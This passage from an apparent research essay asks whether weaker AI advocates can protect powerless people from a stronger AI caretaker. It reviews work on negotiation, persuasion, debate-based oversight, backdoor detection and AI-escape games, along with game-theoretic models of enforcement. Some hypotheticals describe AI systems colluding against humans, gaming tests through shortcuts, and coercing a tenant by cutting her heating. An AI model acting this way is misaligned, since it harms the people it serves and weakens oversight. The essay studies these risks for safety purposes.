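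*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging result for a weak advocate. In each of 1,049 games, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as it reasonably could, while another tried to persuade it to give money to a good cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much it gave, compared with 2 per cent for the agent asking. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. The agents that lost least tended to refuse the first request.

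Training could create this habit in a small model. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 842 turns from games in which two stronger models had given nothing away. Its losses fell from 95 per cent of the money to 1 per cent, and it lost only about 2 per cent even against an opponent they had trained to extract money. But when they fine-tuned a different small model on dialogues in which the assistant was always the persuader, its losses rose from 12 to 84 per cent. A developer who wants a persuasive advocate could therefore produce one that is easy to persuade, though this result comes mainly from one model.

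This could help Ruth if the caretaker needs her consent to move her, because a small model may be able to withhold that consent from a much stronger one. If the caretaker can allocate the flat without her consent, her advocate has to do the asking, and in these games the asker's skill made little difference. The experiment also favoured refusal, because the model holding the money could only lose by giving it away, and the model asking for it was not allowed to deceive or threaten. Ruth's advocate, however, would have to recognise when an offer is worth accepting.

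*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats unequal agents as a new source of inequality and discusses two remedies from the proposals for AI advocates. Krier suggests a baseline service for everyone, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. A baseline service would guarantee Ruth an advocate with some minimum ability, but the caretaker could still be more capable. Credentials wouldn't help her, because she can't choose to negotiate with a less capable caretaker.

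### Judging arguments from a stronger system

An advocate does more than negotiate. Its main disagreement with the caretaker is over whether a forecast is right, and the caretaker could talk it out of a correct objection.

The persuader's ability matters most when the other model already has a view. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had three models of different strengths try to change other models' positions. The strongest succeeded 12.4 percentage points more often than the weakest when the target had an opinion, compared with 6.3 points when it had none. But three targets, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, were persuaded only 6 to 27 per cent of the time, whichever model was arguing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade.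 A small advocate is therefore more likely to give in, but not certain to.

An advocate needs more than stubbornness, because the caretaker will sometimes be right. Research on how a weaker system can judge a stronger one is called *scalable oversight*. In one method, debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each debater will expose errors the judge would have missed.

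Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the results of such oversight change with the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

of their games, or about 9 per cent. They rated each model's skill in debates and compared it with its general ability, using a public leaderboard. More capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, since it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters.

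They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised systems were 400 points more capable overall. In debate, the estimate was 51.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tossed a coin. In three other games, which involved finding malicious code, identifying a liar in the party game Mafia, and stopping a fictional AI from escaping, the estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent. The figures are extrapolations from lines fitted to the results of models available by early 2025, and each debate dataset had only 20 questions.

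*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and 507 human decisions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges answered before and after reading the debate. For comparison, some people instead questioned a single AI expert that argued for one assigned answer.

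| Judge | What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One expert | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Sonnet's fall could be due to chance, but in most settings the weaker AI judges did not gain nearly as much as people did. Combining several people's judgements by weighted vote raised their accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, but no way of combining AI judges helped significantly. When copies of one model discussed the question as a panel, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models, which is another reason to want advocates that differ from one another.

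If the caretaker explains its forecast to Ruth and nobody argues against it, she is much like the people who heard one expert. That comparison may be too pessimistic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an expert does worse when researchers make it defend an answer it would not endorse, whereas an honest caretaker would be defending what it believed.

More rounds of argument can partly make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models with rewards from an AI judge. Models trained with a weakened judge that also saw a rebuttal to the criticism were nearly as accurate as those trained with a normal judge that saw only the first two turns. Ruth's advocate might likewise benefit from the right to reply several times before the caretaker decides.

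None of these experiments quite matches Ruth's situation. The debaters were equally capable and only the judge was weaker, whereas Ruth's advocate has to argue against a stronger system. To reproduce the conditions in which people's judgement improved, Ruth would need a second system as capable as the caretaker to argue her side.

### What a weaker system can still check

A gap in ability matters less when the advocate can test an answer without understanding how the caretaker found it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, when a mathematical proof is written in a formal language, a fairly simple program can check that each step follows from the ones before it, and it will reject a bad step however clever the proof's author is. If the caretaker claims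 that no timetable could give every tenant a morning hospital appointment, it could supply a proof for Ruth's advocate to check with the program. The advocate would still have to make sure that the proof was about the actual tenants and appointments.

Comparing a promise with a record requires even less ability. If the caretaker has promised not to move anyone more than 50 kilometres from their nearest relative without their consent, the advocate can check this with a list of addresses, a list of consents and a map. Noticing a missed delivery is easier still. If the caretaker says that Ruth's inhaler will arrive on Tuesday and she doesn't have it on Wednesday, the advocate can tell that the delivery is late, however the caretaker explains it.

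The advocate needs records that the caretaker can't rewrite, so the tenants should keep their own copies. It also needs the caretaker's promises to be specific enough that a breach would be clear. A caretaker that promises "a suitable flat" can call almost any flat suitable, and a weak advocate may not notice the loophole in time.

The advocate might confirm a flaw in the caretaker's 4,000-page forecast in minutes if someone showed it the right page, but finding an unknown flaw is harder because it has to search without knowing what the flaw looks like. In the code game that Engels and colleagues ran, more capable models were better at producing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from less capable models. This is mildly encouraging, though the backdoors were simple and often obvious to human readers.

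Judging a long-range plan is harder still, because its results come too late to help. Nobody will know for more than a decade whether the drier town would add three years to Ruth's life. Her advocate could break part of the plan into predictions it can test sooner. Suppose the caretaker expected 10 of the last 200 people it moved to be admitted to hospital in their first year, and 26 were. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 16. The advocate could show that something was wrong with the forecasts without knowing which assumption had failed. But accurate one-year predictions would not show that the caretaker is right about fifteen years, since the effects of losing friends might appear slowly.

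Resisting persuasion is difficult for a different reason. An advocate that considers every argument on its merits may face some it can't judge, and a wrong argument may look as good to it as a right one. A fixed rule can protect it on particular points. For example, it could refuse to accept any move unless Ruth had confirmed her decision after a week without contact from the caretaker. The advocate could then lose the argument without giving up her flat, though the caretaker could still persuade Ruth herself.

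### Why independence may widen the gap

The measures that make an advocate independent can also make it less capable. If Ruth wants to hold her advocate's weights herself, so that nobody can change it remotely, she will probably have to use an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight models as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached their scores on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

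How far open-weight models lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look better than they are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released. A caretaker AI could be one of those unreleased models.

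These figures probably understate how far behind a model with a separate training lineage would be. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and other companies of training on Claude's answers. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, the best open-weight model got some of its ability from a proprietary one, and a developer that avoided such help would be further behind. Buyers also can't easily find out whether a model was trained on another model's answers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

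Mozilla also estimated what the lag means in practice. The tasks that leading closed models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person, have been doubling in length every 5.5 months. Open models are about 4.4 months behind, so the ratio between the two is

2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74.

If the caretaker can manage tasks that take a person 12 hours, the advocate can manage tasks of about 7 hours, which might be close enough for much of Ruth's case. The same lag would matter more if progress sped up. If task length doubled every month, a lag of 4.4 months would mean the caretaker could manage tasks about 21 times (2^4.4) as long as the advocate could, leaving the advocate with tasks of only about 34 minutes. Mozilla found that open models have recently been improving faster than closed ones, which would narrow the gap if it continued. Raschka's figures show no such steady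 trend, with lags at release ranging from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Ergo.

Refusing updates has a similar drawback. If Ruth keeps a version of her advocate that she trusts for a year while the caretaker's task length doubles every 5.5 months, the ratio of the caretaker's task length to the advocate's grows by a further factor of 2^(12/5.5), or about 4.5. She would be protected from a corrupted update, but her advocate would gradually become unable to follow the caretaker's reasoning.

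The advocate could recover some of this ability by using a stronger system to look for possible flaws, then judging them itself. It could send that system the forecast, without anything Ruth has told the advocate in confidence, and ask for the ten assumptions most likely to be wrong. It would then test each one against the tenants' records. A false lead would waste some of its time. If the stronger system left out the real flaw, Ruth would be no worse off than before, as long as her advocate did not treat the list as complete.

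## What an advocate can achieve when no human can enforce anything

Ruth's advocate could match the caretaker's ability, run on hardware that nobody else controls, and still get her nothing. One commenter on Greenblatt's post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, supposes that everyone already has a loyal AI representative, then asks what it could do for a labourer whom robots outclass at everything. The labourer has no resources to bargain with, and a cleverer negotiator wouldn't provide any.

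### Bargaining with nothing to withhold

The bargaining model of the mathematician John Nash makes this objection exact. Suppose Ruth and the caretaker can divide 100 units of resources. Each has a disagreement point, meaning what it gets if they reach no agreement. Ruth's is 0 and the caretaker's is d. Write a for Ruth's bargaining skill, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gives Ruth the amount h that makes

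hᵃ × (100 − h − d)¹⁻ᵃ

as large as possible. The two terms are what each side gains by agreeing, weighted by skill. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives a/h = (1 − a)/(100 − h − d), and therefore

h = a(100 − d).

If the caretaker can keep d out of 100 without Ruth's agreement, the two sides together gain 100 − d by agreeing, and Ruth gets a share a of that gain. If the caretaker can keep everything, d is 100 and she gets 0, however skilled her advocate is. Better agents got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal because the buyer and the seller both wanted to trade.

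Now suppose that other AI systems will take 50 units from the caretaker if they detect that it has mistreated someone. If they detect 20 per cent of such cases, the caretaker loses an average of 10 units by taking everything, so d falls to 90. With a skill of 0.5, Ruth gets 5. If her advocate raises the detection rate to 60 per cent, d falls to 70 and she gets 15.

| Chance of detection | What the caretaker keeps without agreement | Ruth's units if her skill is 0.5 | Ruth's units if her skill is 0.9 |
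|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 90 | 5 | 9 |
| 60% | 70 | 15 | 27 |

If a is the skill of Ruth's advocate, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, Ruth gets a × p × F. Suppose F is 50 units, a is 0.5 and p is 20 per cent. Raising the advocate's skill to 0.9 brings Ruth 4 more units, while raising detection to 60 per cent brings her 10 more. The advocate therefore helps her more by informing those who can act than by bargaining, though it can't help her if F is zero.

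The same penalty can make the caretaker keep its promises. If it promises Ruth 15 units and delivers them, it keeps 85. If it breaks the promise, it keeps all 100 but loses 30 on average, leaving 70. This assumes that the other systems detect and punish a broken promise just as they would any other mistreatment.

False reports make the penalty a weaker deterrent. Suppose the advocate's reports also lead the other systems to punish the caretaker in 20 per cent of the cases where it has treated Ruth well. Mistreating her then raises its chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, from 20 to 60 per cent, and Ruth's share falls from 15 units to 10. If the advocate reported mistreatment every time and the other systems always believed it, the caretaker would gain nothing by treating her well, and Ruth would again get 0.

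The model takes the 50 units for granted. In practice, something has to impose that penalty or make it unnecessary.

### A caretaker that wants to get it right

A caretaker that values Ruth's welfare doesn't need the threat of a penalty to provide for her. Suppose it sets aside 20 units for her without being asked, and spends 12 on things she would have chosen and 8 on the move to drier air, which she doesn't want. If her advocate persuades it to redirect 6 of those 8, she gains more than she did by bargaining at 20 per cent detection.

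Without human enforcement, an advocate works more like a witness than a negotiator, and bluffing is harmful. If a caretaker gives more to people who need more, their advocates have a reason to exaggerate. If most advocates claim twice what their clients need, the caretaker will learn to halve every claim, and a client whose advocate tells the truth will get half of what she needs. Evidence the caretaker can check protects her from this. When an advocate has no such evidence, a long record of accurate reports might still get it more attention.

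The caretaker might not recognise an advocate's report as a correction. If its final aim is to maximise years of life, a report that Ruth will be lonely is relevant only if loneliness shortens her life. An advocate can correct the caretaker's mistaken belief about how to help her, but it can do much less if the caretaker's goal is wrong. A later version of the caretaker might also care less about Ruth, and she could do nothing about it.

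It is also hard to know in advance whether a caretaker has the right attitude. Kolt borrows the term "internal point of view" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who take this view of a law judge their own conduct by it, so they obey it even when nobody is watching. Suppose a rule forbids moving tenants without their consent. A caretaker that followed only the wording could turn down Ruth's heating until she agreed to go, while one with an internal point of view would see that this defeats the rule's purpose. But Kolt warns that this attitude may be difficult to distinguish from compliant behaviour, because AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a test without doing what its designers wanted. People might find out which kind of caretaker they have only after they can no longer replace it.

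### Rules from before people lost power

People could try to bind the caretaker while it still needs them. A rule's wording matters less than who can change it. In a study of seventeenth-century England featured in PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when the sovereign can't. If the caretaker can amend Ruth's right to refuse a move, she keeps that right only as long as the caretaker chooses to leave it in place.

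A rule that nobody can formally amend may still lose its force over time. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the caretaker finds an exception or a new interpretation that makes the rule meaningless. The chance that the rule survives 35 years is 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. If advocates halved the annual risk by contesting each new interpretation early, the chance would rise to about 70 per cent. They could reduce the risk this way only if whoever interprets the rule listened to them.

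Kolt describes several ways in which AI lawmakers could weaken the rule of law without repealing any laws. They could change rules faster than people can read them, justify decisions with reasoning that people can't follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. An advocate could help with the first two by explaining the rules to Ruth, but it couldn't help her meet an impossible standard. An AI that helps to write or enforce the rules that govern it also has a reason to go easy on itself. This need not involve scheming. Kolt points out that Anthropic lists several Claude models as co-authors of Claude's constitution because the company invited them to contribute.

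Some commitments don't need an enforcer. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives the example of a device that slashes the tyres of cars that leave a car park by the wrong exit, though he considers such physical devices perhaps the least important way to enforce a rule. For Ruth, the equivalent might be a building with its own boiler and batteries, and locks that the caretaker can't open remotely. This would give her advocate time to argue, but the boiler would need repairs, and the caretaker does those in her city.

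### Other AI systems that need the rules kept

Other AI systems might punish the caretaker, but that would use some of their own resources. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, explain why self-interested parties might punish a wrong done to somebody else, even without a government to make them. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cheat one of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for one period. Only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter cheating.

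In a hypothetical example, the caretaker is in the seller's place, and an energy system and a transport system are the buyers. The caretaker gains 15 units by cheating either system and loses 10 for each one that boycotts it for a month. It therefore comes out 5 units ahead if one system boycotts it, but 5 behind if both do. Each system loses 3 units of trade by joining a boycott.

If the caretaker cheats the energy system, the transport system still has a reason to join the boycott. If the transport system doesn't join, the others will infer that joint punishment no longer works, and the caretaker will be free to cheat both. Suppose the transport system would then lose an average of 2 units a month. It loses 3 units by boycotting, which is worthwhile if the boycott preserves the arrangement for even two more months. If the caretaker expects the others to boycott for this reason, it doesn't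 cheat and nobody has to boycott.

The two buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need an institution, such as a court, to decide whether each act is a breach. Each buyer will support the court if its rulings match that buyer's own view often enough to be better than no deterrence. The rulings also have to be public, clear, stable and impartial, because each buyer must predict what the other will do. Hadfield and Weingast argue that these familiar virtues of law sustain the buyers' joint punishment.

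Ruth has no part in this arrangement because the caretaker would lose nothing if she boycotted it. Hadfield and Weingast note that the law has to protect only those needed to make enforcement effective. The caretaker and the energy and transport systems could treat each other fairly under a legal order that has no rules about moving old women out of their homes.

She might still benefit from a rule written in general terms. If the court punishes every breach of a recorded promise, and the caretaker has recorded a promise not to move her, the rule covers her. But the systems could easily limit the rule to promises between AI systems. A system that expects stronger successors to overtake it might prefer a rule that protects the weak, though even that rule could protect outdated AI systems but not people.

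Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, analyses a similar problem between citizens and their rulers. Citizens have to coordinate to defend their rights, but their different positions make this hard to do unaided, and a ruler can exploit that. Suppose the caretaker can gain 15 units by breaking its promises to the tenants, but would lose 20 if the transport and energy systems both boycotted it. It could offer the transport system 4 units to keep trading. The energy system would then have no reason to boycott alone, and the caretaker would come out 11 units ahead. As long as both systems understand that the caretaker will break its promises only to humans, neither has to fear that it will be next.

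If the court's rules do cover Ruth, her advocate should file its evidence of a breach in a court that both the energy system and the transport system watch. If it told each system separately, each would know what the caretaker did but not whether the other knew, and might hold back for fear of boycotting alone. The advocate should also explain which shared rule the caretaker broke, because that gives the systems more reason to act than the news that Ruth is unhappy. All this assumes that the systems aren't colluding with the caretaker.

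Enforcement strong enough to control the caretaker could also be used against Ruth. Kolt worries that AI systems might detect and punish even the smallest offences, which would make it much harder to resist an unjust law. If Ruth hid in a neighbour's flat on moving day, a human official might pretend not to notice, but an AI enforcer might find her and make her move that morning.

### Helpers who could refuse

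The caretaker may also need other systems to carry out its decisions, as human rulers have always needed soldiers, police and clerks. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, show how this dependence can limit a ruler who would prefer to break the law. Officials who carry out an illegal order risk punishment if the ruler later loses power. If they therefore carry it out badly, the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they would implement well.

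Write t for the chance that the ruler loses power, s for the chance that a helper is then held to account, and K for the penalty. A helper's expected loss from obeying an illegal order is t × s × K. Obedience by the other helpers keeps the ruler in power, so t is lower when they obey. Suppose t is 0.1 if the others obey and 0.3 if they refuse, K is 40 units, and obeying brings the helper 5 units. Dragu and Polborn let helpers choose how much effort to make, but a simple choice between obeying and refusing shows the main effect:

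| Chance of being held to account | Expected loss if the others obey | Expected loss if the others refuse | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.4 | Obeys in either case |
| 60% | 2.4 | 7.2 | Does what it expects the others to do |

An advocate could raise s by keeping a secure record of which system did what to whom. That makes collective refusal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because obedience can still continue if everyone expects it. Dragu and Polborn find that such expectations can matter more than any other factor. They suggest that well-known human rights laws may work partly by giving officials a shared idea of which orders their colleagues will resist. Ruth's advocate could try to do the same by publicising a few simple rules long before the caretaker breaks one.

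The record might have to last for decades. Greece prosecuted members of its military and police within two years of its return to democracy in 1974, but courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended. Ruth may not live to see anyone punished, but the prospect of punishment could still protect her if the transport system plans that far ahead.

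None of this works if the caretaker can't lose power, because t is then zero and so is the expected penalty. Nor does it work if the caretaker does everything itself or through copies that share its goals. Kolt adds that punishment may not deter AI systems even if someone is willing to impose it. Developers may be reluctant to build in sanctions that would lose them money, very capable systems may be impossible to switch off, and an AI's motives may be unlike those of the people and companies that existing law was written for.

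### A state that can't tie its own hands

Kulveit thinks that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens", in addition to their own representatives. Such a state could impose the penalty of 50 units because its job would be to protect people, and advocates could bring it the evidence. But if it controlled everything people depended on and no longer needed their labour or taxes, it would itself be a caretaker, and its citizens would have to rely on its promise to keep serving them.

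Economists have studied why such promises are hard to make. *The Political Coase Theorem* takes Ronald Coase's idea about bargaining, which Krier also draws on, and extends it to politics. It defines the theorem as the claim that, without transaction costs, parties should agree on efficient policies however power is divided between them. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that the theorem fails because those who hold power can't commit themselves not to use it later.

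Suppose a ruler restricts trade, which leaves the country with 100 units, 40 for the ruler and 60 for the citizens. Without the restrictions, it would have 150. The citizens could keep 100 and pay the ruler 50, so both would be better off. But if the ruler keeps power, he can take more than 50 once the country is richer, and if he gives up power first, the citizens can refuse to pay him. No court can enforce the deal on both sides, so the restrictions stay.

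Ruth and the caretaker could lose out in the same way. Her medical history might be worth 10 units to the caretaker for treating other patients, and keeping it private might be worth 6 units to her because it contains evidence for moving her. Both could gain if the caretaker paid her 8 units and promised not to use the history against her. But the caretaker can't make that promise binding, so a careful advocate would advise her to keep the history private. A powerful caretaker could therefore have a selfish reason to want an enforcer that it doesn't control.

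Historical rulers had similar reasons to accept limits. Dragu and Polborn cite work by the economist Roger Myerson on how constitutional limits can develop because a ruler needs to win supporters' trust. But this mainly explains limits that protect useful supporters. If the caretaker can learn all it needs about Ruth from sensors in her flat, it no longer needs her trust.

In the experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*, people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if one side had more of them than the other. Ruth could therefore benefit from a binding promise by the caretaker even if she had nothing to promise in return. But the rules of the experiment guaranteed that people kept their commitments, while outside a laboratory somebody has to enforce them.

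Krier's answer to this problem is open records and automated audits. In the bargaining model, these raise p, the chance of detection. For example, if a billionaire had to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access to a beach, a secret bribe to an official would be easier to spot by comparison. But these measures can't create F, the penalty.

Krier's answer is much stronger for a state made of parts that can punish one another. Suppose separate AI systems run the treasury, the courts and housing, and the treasury can cut the housing system's budget when a court rules against that system. The housing system can then lose funding if an advocate exposes an abuse. Krier and Acemoglu therefore disagree largely about whether a state can stay divided in this way when one part would gain by taking over the others.

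### Guarding an advocate that has power of its own

People could avoid relying on other enforcers by giving the advocate the power to punish. While they still have leverage, they might install a switch that lets Ruth's advocate cut off part of the caretaker's electricity, so that the caretaker loses 50 units. The advocate would know when the caretaker had mistreated Ruth, so p would be 1 and d would be 50. With a skill of 0.5, the advocate could obtain 25 units without anyone else's help.

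But the caretaker would hand those 25 units to whoever held the switch. An advocate with the switch would decide how many of them reached Ruth, so somebody would have to oversee the advocate too. The advocate could also do harm by accident. If 300 tenants' advocates each had such a switch, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of using it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful use in a year would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post expects representatives that serve only their own users to create severe coordination problems, possibly leading to war, unless society has some way to reach a consensus.

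A narrower power would be safer. If each advocate could only delay its own client's move by 30 days, a mistake would affect one flat instead of the electricity supply. The delay would also be of little use to an advocate seeking power for itself. But unless a physical device enforced the delay, it would depend on some other system complying.

Hurwicz's lecture is about this problem. Its title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband can't rely on guards to keep his wife faithful, because he can't trust the guards. If a second set of guards watches the first, a third set has to watch the second, and so on without end. Plato's character Glaucon had thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

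Hurwicz distinguishes two games. The legal game contains only the moves that the rules permit. The true game also contains the illegal moves that players could make and their actual consequences. Enforcement succeeds if players in the true game do better by following the rules. A law that requires Ruth's advocate to be loyal therefore does very little to show whether it will be. That depends on what the advocate could gain in the true game by keeping some of her 25 units, and on who would stop it.

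Hurwicz argues that the chain of guards can end in several ways. It can reach an "intervenor", a person or group whose own ethics rule out corruption and who has enough power or respect to restrain others. It can reach voters, who have both the motive and the power to remove corrupt supervisors. It can also end with officials who act from self-interest. In one example, an agency's staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. These officials were not elected, but exposing the scheme helped their careers and protected them from blame.

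The chain can close into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. If being watched keeps a guard honest, three guards are enough. Ruth's advocate could be one of these guards. It might check the housing system, while a court checks the advocate and the housing system reports any misconduct by the court.

### Whether anyone has to care about people

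Hurwicz believes that intervenors exist, but argues that rules can hold without them. His argument is harder to accept once people have lost all power. Voters can end the chain only if removing an official has some effect, and Ruth's vote has none. The officials behind the sting were selfish, but they expected somebody to reward them for exposing corruption. If people can't offer promotions or any other reward, an AI system has to, and it needs a reason to do so.

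The circle has a similar gap. Suppose the treasure is worth 90 units and the three guards agree to steal it. However they divide it, at least one of them gets 30 or less, so a reward of 31 for exposing the theft would give that guard a reason to talk. Ruth could pay the 31 out of the treasure and keep 59. But exposing the theft recovers nothing unless somebody can take the treasure from the other guards and is willing to give it to her, and a guard strong enough to take it could keep all 90 instead.

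Even a circle that worked perfectly would enforce whatever rule it had. The same three guards could enforce a rule that nobody may take Ruth's home or a rule that AI systems may take anything people can't defend. Self-interest can explain why a rule lasts once everyone expects the others to enforce it, but not why the rule should protect people.

Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, reviews Hurwicz's account and suggests an alternative based on curb sets. A curb set is a group of strategies such that, if everyone expects the others to choose from it, nobody does best by choosing outside it. A society may have several such sets, and which one it ends up in can depend on a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. For example, drivers in some countries keep left because other drivers there do, although keeping right would work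 equally well.

Human law could be a focal point for AI systems. They might inherit a rule that protects everyone's recorded promises, and find that they could change it only by all switching together. People would then be safe as long as nobody organised the switch, even if the people who chose the rule cared about them and no AI system did. This safety would be fragile, because capable AI systems may be much better than people at agreeing to change a convention.

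Hurwicz is therefore right that the guardians don't all have to care about the people they protect. But if no powerful party cares about people, and no rule survives from a time when one did, people are safe only if protecting them happens to serve somebody's interests. Ruth's advocate can't keep her safe just by caring about her, because it has no power, and giving it power would raise the question of who guards it.

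A powerful system might not have to care about people very much to protect them. Suppose that if the court's protection were extended to people, the energy system would lose 0.5 units a month and people would gain 20. A wholly selfish energy system would leave people out, but one that valued a unit for people at more than a fortieth of a unit for itself would include them, because 0.5 ÷ 20 is 1/40. It would then have its own reason to seek accurate reports of what the caretaker does to Ruth, and her advocate could supply them.
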